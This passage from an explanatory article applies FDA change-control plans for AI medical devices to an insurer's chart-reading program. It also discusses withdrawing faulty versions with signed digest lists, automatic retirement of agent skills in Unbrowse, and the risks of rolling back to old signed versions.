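If the plan lists a change and the manufacturer has followed the protocol, the company can then record the change and release it without a new submission. Otherwise it will probably need one. According to FDA, departing from an authorised plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the agency can have it seized.

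Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a plan can cover retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not adding a new kind of prediction. A plan can also extend a skin-lesion tool to more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard, but letting patients use the tool themselves requires a new submission. A plan can therefore cover changes to how a device works, but not to its intended use.

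Several changes together can carry different risks from each change alone, so the impact assessment has to cover both. The FDA also guards against gradual drift. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before those changes. A changed version can serve as the standard only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

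### A change plan for the insurer

The FDA's guidance doesn't apply to an insurer's payment rules, but the insurer could write a similar plan for its program:

| Planned change | Test | Risk to assess |
|---|---|---|
| A BMI threshold between 25 and 35 | Rerun last year's charts and confirm that only the right decisions change | The number in the coverage terms is a misprint |
| A new version of the chart-reading model | Read 500 charts with known values, with a pass mark for each field | The model does worse on charts from one clinic |
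| Another brand of the same drug | Run test cases for each coverage rule | The new brand has a different minimum age |

When the BMI threshold falls from 30 to 27, the only decisions that should change are denials of patients who don't have diabetes, have a BMI of at least 27 but below 30, and have already tried the required treatment. If any other decision changes, the program fails the threshold test. With this plan in place, the insurer could have updated its program on 1 July without another ten-hour review.

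The first two changes also need to be assessed together. If the new model is sometimes wrong by one BMI point, those errors affect only decisions about patients close to the threshold. More patients may have a BMI near 27 than near 30, so the same model could cause more wrong decisions after the threshold falls from 30 to 27.

The approach works less well for the pharmacy website, because nobody can list its future redesigns. The insurer can only set limits, such as allowing a repair to change how the script finds an element but not what it enters. The FDA similarly suggests that manufacturers can define boundaries in advance for updates that software makes automatically.

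Prose skills are harder still, because software cannot test parts of the instructions separately and rewording one sentence may change how a model applies the others. A plan for a SKILL.md file should probably allow changes only to marked values, such as a threshold or a telephone number, and require a review of any new wording.

An insurer that writes its own plan also has no outside authority, so an employee facing a deadline could lower a pass mark until a repair passes. To prevent this, the reviewers should sign the plan itself, and any change to it should need a new review, as the FDA requires in most cases.

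RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt change plans. The FDA is seeking feedback on a competency-based approach to devices that use generative AI, including language models, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Change plans may therefore not be enough on their own to regulate software like the insurer's chart reader.

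### Withdrawing a version

Suppose the insurer learns in September that its July version writes patients' charts to a log that the whole company can read. The insurer then has to stop every copy of that version, including any it has forgotten.

One option is to revoke the reviewer's certificate. The issuing authority announces that it no longer vouches for the reviewer's key, and software that checks for such announcements rejects the key's signatures. This is the right response to a stolen key, but it could cancel the reviewer's approvals of sound programs. With Sigstore it would achieve nothing, because signatures are meant to stay valid after their short-lived certificates expire.

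A signed list of withdrawn digests is more precise. The launcher checks the list before each run and refuses any program on it. The list should expire, for example after 24 hours. Otherwise a server that loses its connection, or whose downloads are blocked by an attacker, could keep using an old list and running a program that has since been withdrawn. If the launcher can't get a current list, it should pass the requests to a person.

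This protects only servers that use the launcher. The insurer can find other exact copies by searching its computers for files with the same digest, but the search will miss a copy with even one added comment. Provenance records can help find those copies if they show which repaired versions, container images and other programs came from the faulty program.

Pinning can keep a fault in use as well. VLM Run's *Version Pinning* describes a service that runs the latest version of a skill unless the customer pins an earlier one. If the pinned version is faulty, the customer won't get the corrected one until somebody changes the pin.

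The insurer also has to find the decisions that a withdrawn version made. Two different files could both appear in the log as "v1.0", so the program should also log the digest of its own file.

### Automatic retirement

*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a system that retires stored procedures automatically. Unbrowse records the requests that a website's pages send to its servers and packages them as skills, so that other agents can fetch data without opening the pages. Every six hours, software on each user's computer runs the stored requests that only read data, compares the structure of each response with the recorded one, and flags missing fields or changed types.

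A skill can be active, deprecated or disabled. It is deprecated when it shows signs of unreliability. Agents can still find it, but it ranks lower in searches. It is disabled when its failures are confirmed, and it doesn't appear in searches until it passes a new check.

Frequent checks greatly reduce the harm from failures they can detect. If a check every six hours caught every way the insurer's program could go stale, the harm in the earlier example would fall from $1,000 a month to about $4. But Unbrowse's checks don't cover requests that change data, such as placing an order, and they can miss a change in a response's meaning if its structure stays the same. They also test whether skills still work, whereas SafeEvolve retires skills that cause harm. Under Unbrowse's checks, a skill that reliably sends data to the wrong place could remain active.

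The rule for retiring skills was also unfinished. The software counted consecutive failures, but Tham and colleagues were still connecting the counter to a threshold that would deprecate a skill automatically. Skyvern mentions a Delaware government website that is unavailable at night and at weekends. If it closed from Friday evening to Monday morning, a skill for it could fail ten checks in a row and still work once the site reopened. A low threshold would therefore be better for suspending a skill than for withdrawing it permanently.

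Removing a skill from search results doesn't delete existing copies. Unbrowse installs skills on users' computers and caches recent matches for 24 hours, so an agent might use a skill after it is disabled in the shared index.

### The danger of going back

When a new version fails, the quickest response is often to restore the previous one. *Dynamic Agent Skills* includes rollback among the ways to govern a skill library, and the FDA's modification protocols also cover it, with criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance.

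For the insurer, rolling back in September would replace one known fault with another. The January version doesn't copy charts into the shared log, but it denies patients with a BMI between 27 and 30. Its signature is still valid and it still passes January's tests, so neither check would block it. An attacker could exploit this by supplying an old, properly signed version with a known security hole.

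The insurer should therefore add a version to the list of withdrawn digests as soon as it learns of a serious fault in it, even if a newer version has replaced it. The launcher can also refuse any version older than the current one unless a reviewer signs an exception. Before signing, the reviewer should run the old version against the current tests and coverage terms. The January version would fail, so the insurer would have to suspend the program and assign a person to decide roughly four requests a day until a corrected version passes review.
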